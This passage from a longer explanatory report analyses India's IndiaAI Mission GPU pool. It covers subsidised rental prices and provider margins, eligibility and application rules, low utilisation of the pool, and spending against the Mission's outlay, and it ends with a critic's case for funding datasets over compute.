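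The comparison is less certain for late 2026, because world rental prices can change a lot in a year and the Mission does not appear to have published a newer comparison than Vaishnaw's. At the current exchange rate, the on-demand L1 price is $1.65 an hour for the H100 and $3.47 for the B200. A senior official told Business Standard in October that L1 prices were much lower than GPU prices anywhere else, but gave no foreign price for either chip. World H100 prices would have to fall below 99 cents an hour, two-fifths of the lower end of Vaishnaw's range, before an Indian user with a full subsidy could rent one for less abroad.

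### Can providers make money at these prices?

Providers have said little in public about their margins, but officials told Business Standard that the industry had asked to sell GPU time worldwide, and that the government had agreed so that the companies would stay profitable until Indian demand picked up. Foreign customers would pay higher, commercial rates. For its latest round, the government has also offered to buy five years of GPU time in advance, which suggests that the existing terms don't give providers a comfortable return.

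A provider's earnings depend heavily on how many hours it can sell. Cloud companies plan for full use of their chips to recover their investment within three years, according to Outlook Business. An H100 rented at ₹153 for every hour of three years would bring in ₹40 lakh, or about $43,000. H100s have typically sold for $25,000 to $40,000 each, and the provider must also pay for the rest of the server, the network, electricity, staff and interest. That leaves a thin margin at best. If customers rented the chip for only half of those hours, it would bring in less than $22,000, which would not cover the price of the chip itself.

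This estimate is rough, and companies that bought their chips at a discount or had already recovered part of the cost from other customers would do better. Providers whose H100s were running before the Mission began may be in this position, which would explain why E2E could bid ₹170 when others wanted more.

An oddity in the May price list hints at what a provider would have charged without the L1 system. MeitY took separate bids for one, two, four and eight chips of each type. Netmagic had the lowest price for the H200 SXM in all four sizes:

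| H200 SXMs rented together | Price per hour | Price per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ₹140 | ₹140 |
| 2 | ₹680 | ₹340 |
| 4 | ₹1,360 | ₹340 |
| 8 | ₹1,125 | ₹141 |

Four H200s cost more than eight on this list. The January round had produced L1 prices for one chip and for eight, and Netmagic matched both exactly. For two or four chips, it had no earlier price to match and asked for ₹340 per chip (almost $4 at the time), 2.4 times as much. The requirement to match old prices apparently had exceptions, since Netmagic's price for a single H100 NVL was higher than January's. Still, ₹340 is probably closer than ₹140 to what the company wanted for an H200.

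A weaker rupee has squeezed providers further. They buy chips at dollar prices, but the L1 prices are in rupees and a place on the list lasts three years. Between early 2025 and December 2026, the dollar value of a ₹153 GPU-hour fell by about 7 per cent, from $1.77 to $1.65.

Permission to sell abroad would help providers with idle chips, but it would also give them a reason to favour foreign customers. This would not harm Indian users as long as the pool has chips to spare. If demand in India catches up with supply, a provider will earn more by renting an H100 to a company overseas than to an Indian start-up at the L1 price.

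## Who can use the GPUs, and what are the approved projects?

Indian start-ups, small firms, researchers, students and government bodies can apply for GPU time through the IndiaAI compute portal. The Mission had approved 190 projects by March 2026 and 237 by July. Most seem to be small. All 237 together may use about half as many GPU-hours as Sarvam received for its language model. The government appears to count that model separately from the 237 projects.

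### Who is eligible

IndiaAI's *Are You Eligible?*, a page on the portal, sets out the tests that applicants must pass:

- Researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each), 150 citations in total, or a publication in an AI-related journal with an impact factor above 2.5.
- Start-ups need official recognition from the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade, experience in AI, and either ₹50 lakh ($54,000) in annual revenue or ₹1 crore ($108,000) in funding.
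- Students need an IndiaAI fellowship or, it seems, AI projects and a relevant course of study.

According to the page, some other applicants need either four years' experience in AI or a letter from IndiaAI's chief executive, a senior civil servant or the head of their organisation. These rules probably cover government bodies and newcomers who can't pass the main tests. Some route like this must exist, because the Mission has approved projects from "early-stage" start-ups and researchers.

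The journal test suits AI researchers poorly because they publish much of their best work at conferences, which have no impact factor. A recent PhD graduate with two strong conference papers could fail all three tests for researchers. The revenue test also suits the scheme poorly, since the scheme is meant to help firms that cannot afford GPUs, but a start-up must already have customers or investors to pass.

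### From registration to a running GPU

IndiaAI describes the application process in the portal's list of frequently asked questions:

1. The applicant logs in with a government digital identity such as DigiLocker, fills in a form and uploads proof of eligibility, which an official checks.
2. The applicant submits a project proposal, covering the technical approach and expected impact, with a draft bill based on the price list and any request for a subsidy.
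3. The portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours. Larger ones go to a committee, the PMEC (Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee).
4. The user must start within 30 calendar days or the approval expires.

A request for 5,000 GPU-hours would cover one GPU for seven months, or an eight-GPU server for 26 days. That is enough to adapt an existing model but far too little to build a large one. The 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need 17 times as many GPU-hours on H100s.

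The threshold is set in hours, whatever the chip costs. At the full 40 per cent subsidy, 5,000 hours cost the Mission ₹90,000 on an L4 and about ₹6.5 lakh on a B200. A start-up can therefore get about seven times as much public money without review by choosing a B200 over an L4.

Applicants submit requests between the 1st and the 25th of each month, and the committee publishes its list of approved users on the 10th of the next month. Someone who finishes a proposal a day after the 25 June deadline has to wait until 1 July to submit it and until 10 August, instead of 10 July, for the result.

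Applicants choose their own GPUs and can easily choose badly, because some GPUs cost more than faster ones or ones with more memory. In IndiaAI's guide for applicants, eight H100 PCIe chips cost ₹2,008 an hour in March 2026, while eight of the faster SXM version cost ₹1,224. Eight A100s with 40 gigabytes of memory each cost almost three times as much as eight with 80 gigabytes. The guide tells users to make their own technical assessment before applying, which is sound advice but hard for a small team without an experienced engineer to follow.

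### The 190 projects, and then 237

IANS gave the full breakdown of the projects approved by March 2026:

| Type of user | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government entities | 78 | 41% |
| Start-ups and small firms | 46 | 24% |
| Early-stage start-ups | 30 | 16% |
| Academia and researchers | 27 | 14% |
| Students | 5 | 3% |
| Early-stage researchers | 4 | 2% |
| Total | 190 | 100% |

Government bodies have more projects than any other group, although the government usually presents the pool as a service for start-ups and academics. When a government body rents a GPU, taxpayers normally pay the full cost, through both the subsidy and the body's own budget.

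Students had only five of the approved projects, although the Mission plans to support 13,500 students with fellowships. Many may use a professor's account or a free service elsewhere. A student who wants to try an idea for a weekend is also unlikely to write a proposal and a draft bill.

The number of approved projects rose by 47 in the four months after Prasada's statement. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, an August story, gives totals of 237 projects and 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours. The same figures had already appeared in an ANI story of 22 July, *IndiaAI Mission*. Neither story breaks the figures down by type of user.

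The average project therefore has about 39,300 GPU-hours, enough to run one eight-GPU server for nearly seven months. On H100s at the on-demand price, the Mission would pay ₹24 lakh ($26,000) of the bill and the user ₹36 lakh ($39,000). Together, the 237 grants would use the whole pool for about ten days.

The number of users also differs from the number of projects. veda.ng lists user counts from a February 2026 parliamentary reply that add up to 305, compared with 190 projects in March. The user categories may overlap, and one project can have several users. The portal's front page has shown 197 "end users", which is close to the March project count.

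### Four grants

IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* is a public register of grants, with columns for the applicant, the number and type of GPUs, the provider, the subsidy and the length of the project. It has no column for what the project is about or how many hours the user has run. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies*, a press report from mid-2025 that survives as a forum post, picked out several entries:

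| User | GPUs | Total bill | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | 4,096 H100 SXMs | ₹246.71 crore | ₹98.68 crore |
| A government user | 12, either H100 NVLs or H200s | Over ₹1.06 crore | Not reported |
| A start-up founder | 1 H100 SXM | ₹341.20 | None |
| An early-stage researcher | 1 A100 (40 GB) | ₹284 | ₹113.60 |

The founder's bill equals two hours at the January 2025 price of ₹170 an hour, plus ₹1.20 for a gigabyte of storage. It looks like a trial run. If the count of 190 includes grants like this, a "project" can range from a few hours of testing to months of work on a dozen GPUs.

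Sarvam had 93 per cent of the 4,423 GPUs allocated by then and 88 per cent of the ₹111.85 crore in subsidies. The government user in the table had several other grants, which brought its subsidies to more than ₹11 crore. All the other users shared about ₹2 crore.

### What "approved" means

Under the tender terms that NDTV reported, an approval lets a user rent GPUs at the agreed price, usually with a limit on the subsidy. The Mission pays nothing until the user incurs charges. A user who does not start within 30 days loses the approval, and the government has not explained whether it then removes the project from its count of approved projects.

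The government has not stated whether the 237 projects include the teams building foundation models, but the GPU-hours strongly suggest that they do not. Sarvam's grant alone was for 17.9 million GPU-hours, nearly twice the total sanctioned for all 237 projects, so that total must leave out at least Sarvam's grant. The parliamentary replies also list the foundation model teams separately, with 12 teams in March and 20 proposals in August.

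The subsidies in the public register, which IndiaAI says total ₹1,325.87 crore, support the same conclusion. Even if all 9.3 million hours were on B200s, the most expensive of the main chips, a 40 per cent subsidy would come to only ₹120 crore. Most of the remaining ₹1,200 crore has almost certainly gone to foundation model teams, since Sarvam's award was in the register from the start.

The project count is a fair guide to how many organisations have used the ordinary application route, but it leaves out the pool's largest users.

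### Seven-day leases and short contracts

Some users complain that they can't keep a GPU for long enough. Abhijeet Kate, co-founder of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions, told Akshita Singh that a "seven-day lease cap" creates an operational risk for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specialised data. A start-up that needed eight GPUs for ten days would lose them after seven. It could save its progress, but its engineers would have to wait, and they could continue only if it got another lease.

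A weekly limit would be worse for inference, because a company can't move its chatbot to new servers every week without risking an interruption. Kate estimates that more than 60 per cent of the start-ups requesting access want GPUs for inference. He also objects to short contracts and uncertain prices. A company that has promised its customers a fixed price for a year can lose money if its computing costs rise during that year.

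It isn't clear where the seven-day cap comes from. The portal's FAQ does not mention one, and the official price lists include rates for one, six and twelve months. Sarvam had its GPUs for six months. The government user's grant of 12 GPUs also appears to be long, since its bill would cover about twelve months at the January 2025 price for a year's rental of H200s. The cap may therefore apply only to some providers or to smaller requests, but it would still affect many of the start-ups Kate describes.

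### Who should come first?

IndiaAI bases the number of GPUs a user gets on the user's eligibility, the hours requested and whether the user wants a subsidy. The published rules don't reserve a share for any group or set out how the committee would choose between two good proposals if it could not approve both.

Omprakash Subbarao of FSID CORE told Singh that serving applicants only in the order they apply favours institutions that already have staff to write proposals and handle paperwork. He would give researchers in multilingual language technology and AI safety a baseline allocation that is as easy as possible to get. Start-ups with products of public value would also get a first allocation, and more if they showed results.

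Hari Balaji, a technology consulting partner at EY India, would concentrate the subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players", such as frontier AI start-ups, academic consortia and research-led laboratories, rather than spread them broadly. He argues that the benefits of scale grow disproportionately in frontier models. Ten teams with 400 GPUs each cannot train a model that needs 4,000 GPUs working together.

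Sarvam's share of the GPUs in mid-2025 shows that the Mission already does much of what Balaji recommends. The government also chose Sarvam competitively, from 67 applicants, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. In practice, the Mission awards a few large allocations by contest and puts everyone else in a monthly queue.

Subbarao's proposal would take little from the large awards. Giving 1,000 researchers 5,000 GPU-hours each would require 5 million GPU-hours, less than a third of Sarvam's grant. As long as many GPUs in the pool are idle, a small user rarely takes one that a large user needs. The two proposals compete more directly for the subsidy budget and for the few clusters big enough to train a large model.

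An older government programme divides its machines among users in fixed shares. At its host institutions, the National Supercomputing Mission (2025) reserves 60 per cent of each machine for the host's own users, 20 per cent for the programme's applications and 20 per cent for small firms and nearby institutions. Fixed shares protect groups that are bad at writing proposals, but they can leave machines idle when one group has little work to run.

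*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), a commentary from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank, argues that the review itself is the problem because applicants save money but lose time waiting for approval. It proposes vouchers that users could spend immediately on any cloud service that meets common technical standards. In return, users would have to publish the models and datasets they make, which the portal does not require. Vouchers would spare applicants the monthly queue, but the same budget would buy fewer GPU hours unless the cloud companies matched the tender prices. Many start-ups would also refuse to publish a model they hoped to sell.

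The government's public position is closer to broad access. S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, said in Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute* that the government had "underwritten the market" so that researchers, start-ups, small firms and students could afford AI computing. The end-user policy, as MeitY described it to parliament in March 2026, does not rank the eligible groups. The ministry does not appear to have responded publicly to the complaints about seven-day leases.

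## How much of the pool is being used?

Approved users were running work on about a fifth of the pool's GPUs in early 2026, according to a letter from IndiaAI to the providers. The government does not appear to have published a usage figure since. In October 2026 a senior official said too few users in India were taking up the GPUs. That same month, Indian companies complained of waiting three to six months to get any.

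### The letter to the providers

*The Economic Times* reported on the letter in March 2026. Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out*, which carries the opening of the story, gives the share in use as "only a fifth". veda.ng lists three counts from the letter:

| Stage | GPUs | Share of committed GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Committed by providers | 33,099 | 100% |
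| Assigned to users | 12,638 | 38% |
| Used | 7,418 | 22% |

Against the 38,231 GPUs that Prasada announced later that month, 33 per cent were assigned and 19 per cent were in use.

Four-fifths of the unused GPUs (20,461) had no assigned user. The other 5,220 were assigned but not in use. Some delay is normal, because users have 30 days to start after approval. If every user took the full 30 days and then ran work for six months, only about one in seven assigned GPUs would be waiting at any time, but according to the letter, two in five were. Some teams may have been preparing their data or looking for money to pay their share of the cost, while others may have been waiting for a provider to install the chips.

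IndiaAI has not published the letter, and the date of the counts is unknown. The date matters because a single large team can change the count by thousands of GPUs when it starts or finishes. It is also unclear whether a provider counts a GPU as "utilised" whenever a customer is paying for it or only when a program is running on it. If a team reserved 64 GPUs for a month and left half of them idle, the first method would give 64 and the second 32.

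The Takshashila Institution reported 15,114 GPUs in use and just over 300 users in February 2026. The GPU count is twice the letter's figure for use, although the two appeared only a month apart. Takshashila was probably counting GPUs allocated to users, since 15,114 is 40 per cent of the pool, close to the letter's 38 per cent for assigned GPUs. Even with the higher count, Takshashila called the portal "heavily underutilised".

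### Hours granted and hours available

GPU-hours offer a second way to measure demand. If every GPU in the pool ran all year, the pool would supply:

38,231 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 335 million GPU-hours.

By August 2026 the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for its 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*. That is 2.8 per cent of the pool's capacity for a year, enough to run about 1,060 GPUs continuously for that year.

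The 2.8 per cent figure understates demand, because it almost certainly leaves out Sarvam's 17.9 million GPU-hours and the grants to other foundation model teams. So it is best read as the share of the pool that ordinary applicants have asked for and received.

Foundation model teams were probably using more than 5,000 of the 7,418 GPUs that the letter lists as in use, because the ordinary projects would have needed only about 2,100 even if they had used all their hours within six months. If Sarvam's six months with 4,096 H100s were under way when IndiaAI took the count, those GPUs would account for 55 per cent of all the GPUs in use. If the six months had already ended, use may have been much higher a few months earlier.

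The subsidies in the public register allow a rough estimate of all the hours granted, including those for foundation models. They had reached ₹1,325.87 crore by May 2026, according to IndiaAI. Sarvam's grant can serve as a guide to how many GPU-hours that money represents:

- If the register records 40 per cent of each bill, as it did for Sarvam, a GPU-hour accounts for about ₹55 of subsidy. The total would then be about 240 million GPU-hours.
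- If it now records the whole bill for foundation model teams, a GPU-hour accounts for about ₹138, and the total would be about 96 million.

The lower estimate, 96 million hours, fits the letter better. It would mean about ten months of use for each of the 12,638 assigned GPUs. The higher estimate would mean more than two years each, though the price lists offer no rental longer than 12 months. The number of assigned GPUs may have risen after the letter, so the true total could lie between the two estimates.

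The Mission had granted 96 million GPU-hours, enough to fill the whole pool for three and a half months. The portal had been open for 14 months by then, although the pool was smaller for the first few months. Users may also not have run all of the granted hours yet. On this estimate, as in the letter, users had not taken up most of the pool's capacity.

### Why are so many GPUs unused?

According to Telecom Live, *The Economic Times* blamed slow deployment and allocation, and the finances of the companies that would use the GPUs. Other observers put more weight on the eligibility rules or on weak demand.

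Slow installation can explain only part of the gap. Providers had installed about 17,300 GPUs by June 2025. Even if they had added none by the following March, the 7,418 in use would have been only 43 per cent of those installed, leaving about 9,900 without Mission users. Some of these may have been serving other customers, since companies such as Yotta and E2E also run ordinary cloud businesses. IndiaAI would presumably count a GPU as unused if its owner had rented it to a bank at a commercial price.

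Installation schedules may still have held back the largest users. Yotta's 8,192 B200s, the most powerful chips in the pool, seem to have been due only in January 2026. A team that wanted thousands of them could not have started much before the letter.

Slow allocation probably matters most for large teams. The monthly approval cycle may delay an ordinary applicant by a month or two, but most ordinary projects are small. The government chose Sarvam in April 2025 and three more teams in May, and had shortlisted 12 by February 2026, according to veda.ng. Nine awards as large as Sarvam's would fill the pool, so each month the government takes to choose such a team can leave thousands of GPUs idle.

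Even the subsidised price can be too high for ordinary users. A start-up can qualify for the scheme with ₹50 lakh in annual revenue, but running one server with eight H100s all year would cost it about ₹64 lakh ($69,000) after the subsidy.

Building a model costs far more. Dileep Gupta, co-founder of the software company Appinventiv, estimates that renting GPUs for a 10-billion-parameter language model costs ₹15 crore to ₹20 crore, according to Outlook Respawn's *India's GPU Rental Market Grows as AI Compute Access Lags* (2026). The single training run in the earlier examples would cost only about ₹1.3 crore on H100s before the subsidy. Gupta's figure may allow for test runs, failed runs, more training data or higher prices. After the Mission's 40 per cent subsidy, a start-up would still owe at least ₹9 crore.

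Some start-ups have a cheaper option than the portal. In Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026), Rahul Agarwalla, managing partner at the investment firm SenseAI Ventures, argues that affordability is not an issue in a start-up's first year because cloud companies give it free credits. A founder with free credits has little reason to write a proposal for GPUs at ₹92 an hour. By the time the credits run out, the start-up may have built its product around the cloud company's software, which makes it harder to move.

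Kanishk Agrawal, chief technology officer at the IT company Judge Group India, told Singh that the large cloud companies also offer developer tools, managed services and technical support along with credits. Omprakash Subbarao of FSID CORE worries about reliability and wants providers to guarantee a level of service that researchers can plan around. He pointed to past downtime at AIRAWAT, a government AI supercomputer. AIRAWAT is separate from the pool, so its downtime is weak evidence about the pool's private providers, but a team that has lost work on one public service may be wary of another.

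The Takshashila Institution puts more of the blame on the application process. It warned in 2025, according to veda.ng, that the eligibility hurdles would leave the Mission's GPUs underused. In February 2026 it suggested that low use "may simply be a result of bureaucratic hurdles". The small number of users fits this explanation, and the rules exclude some capable people. But easier access for small users would not fill the pool, because keeping every GPU busy would take about 67,000 grants a year of 5,000 GPU-hours each, the limit for automatic approval.

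Eligibility rules have a larger effect on companies that already have plenty of customers, because they exclude most of the established businesses that could rent hundreds of GPUs without a subsidy. That makes sense for a subsidy, but it means demand for the pool has to come from the users with the least money.

*Hyperscaler Heaven* (2026), a report by the US research firm Rhodium Group, attributes the low use of India's computing capacity mainly to weak demand. It describes that capacity as "severely underutilized at home, despite subsidized rates", and forecasts that the country's new data centres will serve mainly foreign customers. The report covers all of India's data centres, so it does not show how much of the pool's low use comes from the Mission's own rules. But if Rhodium is right about demand, a faster application process would increase the pool's use only a little.

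The kind of work start-ups do supports Rhodium's view. Abhijeet Kate of digiCloud Solutions told Singh that training accounts for about 80 per cent of the GPU-hours consumed, although most start-ups asking for access want inference. About a quarter of demand is for fine-tuning, and only a few companies train large models over long periods. Agrawal's own company mostly fine-tunes and runs existing models, because building one from scratch takes too much computing power and data. A company like this may need to rent only a few GPUs, or none if it uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and pays by the token.

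Demand for large training runs may also be limited. Rhodium finds that India's attempts to build frontier models from scratch have "run into walls", and that Chinese models are an attractive starting point. Adapting an existing model usually takes a small fraction of the computing power needed to train a new one. Indian teams could therefore produce more useful models while using less of the pool.

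All these explanations probably account for part of the gap, but weak demand from large users matters most. Thousands of installed GPUs were available, and ordinary applicants could not have used them all even under much easier rules. Only foundation model teams, or large companies outside the scheme, use enough GPU-hours to do that.

### What do the government and the providers say?

A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that "there is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." Since March, the Mission had approved at least 47 more projects, but it had also listed thousands more chips. If the number in use were still 7,418, it would be 16 per cent of the 45,081 chips in IndiaAI's current table.

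Providers also seem to see weak demand as the main problem, since they asked for permission to sell GPU time abroad. E2E told Inc42 in June 2025 that all of its promised GPUs were available, so slow installation cannot explain any idle GPUs there.

The government's plan to buy five years of time on 10,000 new GPUs would protect providers from low demand, but it wouldn't increase demand. The purchase would total 438 million GPU-hours, 47 times as many as the Mission had sanctioned for its 237 projects. The government would pay for any hours that went unused.

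A large advance purchase could still raise use if the government gave the GPU time away or charged much less for it. It would already have paid for the GPUs, so letting a student use an idle one would cost it almost nothing extra. The official did not tell Business Standard what users would pay.

### Why are companies waiting for GPUs when others are idle?

Two weeks after the official's remark about low uptake, Business Standard reported that Indian companies could not get GPUs fast enough. Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the payments company Juspay, said suppliers had promised the company GPUs in three to six months. "Right now, I don't have enough GPUs, and I am bottlenecked," Lalwani said. Gokul N A, founder of the robotics company CynLr, described waits of three or four months for a GPU card. Agarwalla said demand was outstripping supply.

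Much of the apparent contradiction arises because these companies want something the portal doesn't offer. Gokul was talking about buying cards. A robotics company may need them in its own laboratory or inside a machine, and a rented H100 in a Navi Mumbai data centre can't meet that need. Gokul also said the price of industrial-grade chips can double or triple, which the Mission's subsidy doesn't address.

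Juspay's case is less clear, because Lalwani complained that it was hard to get GPUs "allocated", which could mean either renting or buying them. The company appears to want GPUs under its own control so that it can run open models at a fixed cost instead of paying for every token. It probably could not use the portal as a start-up anyway, because it was founded in 2012 and official recognition as a start-up normally ends ten years after founding.

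The two groups also differ in contract length. Agarwalla said that three-year commitments make it easier to secure GPUs, but that start-ups struggle to predict their needs so far ahead. The Mission's price lists stop at 12 months, and some users report leases of only seven days. A company that runs a model for its customers every day needs the same GPUs for years, so a short lease may be of little use to it, even if it is cheap.

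Companies with steady work also have a good reason to buy GPUs. Industry analysis cited by Outlook Respawn suggests that renting is cheaper for a company that would use a GPU less than 40 per cent of the time, and that owning makes more sense at 70 per cent or more. The heaviest users therefore tend to join the queue to buy, leaving the rental market with customers whose needs come and go. GPUs for rent would then be idle some of the time even if total demand for computing power were high.

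A less convincing explanation is that older chips sit unused while companies wait for the newest models. Most of the pool's chips are H100s or better, and Ashish Taneja, founding partner of the investment firm growX ventures, told Business Standard that losing three or four months hurts a team "far more than a chip being a generation old". Founders who agree would accept an older GPU if they could have it immediately.

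None of this fully explains why providers don't rent their idle GPUs to the companies in the queue at commercial prices. Providers may not have bought some of those GPUs yet. The official count treats a GPU that a provider has listed but not bought as unused, even though customers can't rent it. If installation had stopped in June 2025, up to 15,800 of the 33,099 committed GPUs could have been in this category. The real number was probably much lower by October 2026, but the government has not published it.

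Other GPUs may be available only in small groups, so a provider could have idle chips but no room for a large customer. The official's remark and the companies' complaints can therefore both be true. The pool has too few approved users for the GPUs it offers, while companies outside it are waiting for hardware they can own or keep for years.

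## How much public money has been spent, and is compute the right thing to fund?

By 9 February 2026, 23 months after the Cabinet approved the Mission, IndiaAI had received ₹401 crore ($43 million), or 3.9 per cent of the five-year outlay. By May it had granted users more than three times as much in GPU subsidies. Part of the gap arises because the state pays nothing on a grant until someone uses a GPU. Some critics worry less about the slow spending than about the plan itself, which sets aside 44 per cent of the money for compute and 2 per cent for datasets.

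### The outlay by pillar

The government first disclosed how it had divided the money in December 2024, according to Agrawal (2024), in *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*. A reply to the Rajya Sabha later that month, MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), gives the full list:

| Pillar | Outlay (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Foundation models (then "Innovation Centre") | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
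| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

Sarvam's computing bill of ₹246.71 crore, for one company over six months, is larger than the whole five-year outlay for datasets.

These figures are planned spending, but the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which oversees MeitY, printed them under the heading "Total Expenditure" in its March 2026 report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*. The government has not published how much it has actually spent on each pillar, according to veda.ng.

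### From outlay to cash

Reports on the Mission's finances often mix up five different amounts:

- Outlay: the most the Mission may spend over its five years.
- Budget estimate: the sum the government sets aside for a financial year, which runs from April to March.
- Revised estimate: a new figure for the same year, which the finance ministry sets after seeing how much a programme spent in the first six months.
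- Cash: the money that MeitY has spent on the Mission or that IndiaAI has received.
- Subsidy granted: the most the Mission will pay towards the bills of approved users.

The yearly figures below are in ₹ crore. All but the last column come from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). The last column comes from *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* (2026), an essay by Tarry Singh, the founder of an AI consultancy.

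| Year | MeitY asked for | Budget | Revised | MeitY spent | IndiaAI received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173 | 19.24 | 21.79 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 800 | 256.86 by 31 December | 379.15 by 9 February |
| 2026-27 | 2,000 | 1,000 | – | – | – |

The two sums in the last column add up to ₹400.94 crore. veda.ng gives the same total and traces it to MeitY's answer to question 1668 in the Rajya Sabha on 13 February 2026. IndiaAI's receipts for 2024-25 are ₹2.55 crore higher than MeitY's spending. IndiaAI may have returned the difference, because agencies return unspent money to the treasury at the end of the year.

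The ₹800 crore cited in some articles is the revised estimate for 2025-26, which was the ceiling for the year's spending. *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026), by the physicist and newspaper columnist Nishant Sahdev, describes it as "actual utilisation". By 9 February 2026, IndiaAI had received less than half of that amount. To reach the ceiling, it would have needed another ₹421 crore in the last seven weeks of the financial year, more than it had received since the Mission began. The final figure for 2025-26 should appear in the budget papers of February 2027, since those of February 2026 gave the actual spending for 2024-25.

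Spending sped up that winter. By 9 February, IndiaAI had received ₹122 crore more than MeitY had spent by 31 December. Some of that money may have gone to the India AI Impact Summit, which MeitY held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February. MeitY told the committee that the summit had affected its spending, so the increase doesn't show that people were using more GPUs.

Slow spending has also made the Mission's budgets smaller. MeitY told the committee that the finance ministry cut its budget midway through 2025-26 because several programmes, including the Mission, had spent little in the first half of the year. The finance ministry also considers past spending when it sets the next budget, and for 2026-27 it gave the Mission half of what MeitY requested. MeitY can ask for more during the year.

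Even if the Mission spends all of its ₹800 crore for 2025-26 and ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27, it will have used less than 18 per cent of the outlay after three years. It would then have to spend about ₹4,280 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the current budget. Only the FutureSkills pillar has longer, with eight years of funding. Tarry Singh expects the government to trim the outlay quietly through small annual budgets, which is likely given these figures.

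### How can the grants be larger than the cash?

The total subsidy in IndiaAI's public register was about ₹112 crore in mid-2025 and ₹1,325.87 crore by May 2026. The later figure is 3.3 times the cash that IndiaAI had received for all seven pillars by February.

A grant limits how much the Mission will pay. Suppose a start-up gets approval to run eight H100s for six months at the on-demand price. The Mission's 40 per cent share would be about ₹21 lakh, and the register would show that whole sum before the Mission had paid anything. After two months of continuous use, the Mission would owe about ₹7 lakh. If the start-up then stopped, the Mission would not pay the other ₹14 lakh.

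Large grants to foundation model teams widen the gap between money announced and money released. In September 2025 MeitY announced awards of ₹1,500 crore, including ₹989 crore for BharatGen, which builds models for Indian languages (Agarwal, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*). BharatGen's award alone was about two and a half times all the cash IndiaAI had received by February 2026. Tarry Singh writes that the ministry pays such awards as teams reach agreed milestones.

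The Takshashila Institution's budget note *India AI Mission* (3 February 2026) reports that more than 85 per cent of the GPU subsidy went to Indian generative AI models. It describes the total subsidy, then more than ₹1,100 crore, as "disbursed". But IndiaAI had received only ₹401 crore for all its work by 9 February, so most of the subsidy must still have been unpaid.

The government's payment rules allow IndiaAI to make grants long before it has the cash. MeitY told the committee that it releases money to its agencies "just-in-time", meaning when they need it. IndiaAI therefore cannot build a reserve to match its grants, and each year's budget has to cover the bills that arrive that year.

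### How much of the low spending comes from the design?

The compute pillar's outlay is ₹45.6 lakh ($49,000) for each of the 10,000 GPUs in the original target, roughly enough to have bought an H100 and its share of a server. Instead, the Mission left private providers to buy the GPUs and pays about ₹61 an hour towards the rent. At that rate, ₹45.6 lakh would subsidise one H100 running continuously for eight and a half years.

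If users had kept 10,000 H100s busy for all five years of the Mission, a 40 per cent subsidy would have cost ₹2,680 crore, about three-fifths of the compute outlay, so the Mission would have underspent even if it had fully met its target. Free compute for foundation model teams would raise the cost, because the Mission pays the full price of each hour they use, two and a half times the 40 per cent subsidy.

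Low use reduces the bill further. Treating every GPU as an H100 gives a rough idea of what the subsidy costs in a year:

| GPUs running all year | With a 40% subsidy | With a full subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 7,418, the number in use in early 2026 | ₹398 crore | ₹994 crore |
| 38,231, the whole pool | ₹2,050 crore | ₹5,120 crore |

The providers, not taxpayers, bear the cost of the idle GPUs. Most of the saving on compute comes from too few people using the pool, so the low spending is not a sign of thrift.

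The design cannot explain the low spending on the other pillars, because fellowships and grants to start-ups don't depend on how many hours a GPU runs. Those pillars have a combined outlay of ₹5,809 crore. Even if all the money IndiaAI received by February had gone to them, it would have covered only 7 per cent of that outlay.

Slow preparation, the reason MeitY gave the committee, is a better explanation there. The ministry said the Mission's early work had gone into setting up the organisation, consulting interested parties and writing guidelines. In December 2024, nine months after the Cabinet approved the Mission, MeitY was still consulting on how to support start-ups at different stages. The start-up pillar aims to finance 1,050 companies, but the result the government has publicised most is a programme in France for ten.

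Committee members also asked why the ministry was taking so long to procure the 10,000 GPUs it had promised, according to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026). By then the government was advertising a pool almost four times that size. The members seem to have expected the state to buy GPUs, while the ministry was counting GPUs that companies offered for rent.

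MeitY plans to buy five years of time on another 10,000 GPUs. At ₹115 per GPU-hour, roughly the average L1 price, this would cost about ₹5,040 crore, more than the entire compute outlay, though users' payments could cover part of it.

### The case for data

Sahdev compares compute to a stove and data to the ingredients, and argues that India is spending its money on the stove. His argument runs as follows:

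1. The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls every year, whether or not India pays for it.
2. GPUs lose their value quickly. They are outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight.
3. Good data in Indian languages is getting scarcer. Text written by machines is filling the web, elderly speakers are dying without anyone recording them, and stricter privacy laws make data more expensive to collect.
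4. The next rupee should therefore go to data, which India may not be able to get later at any price.

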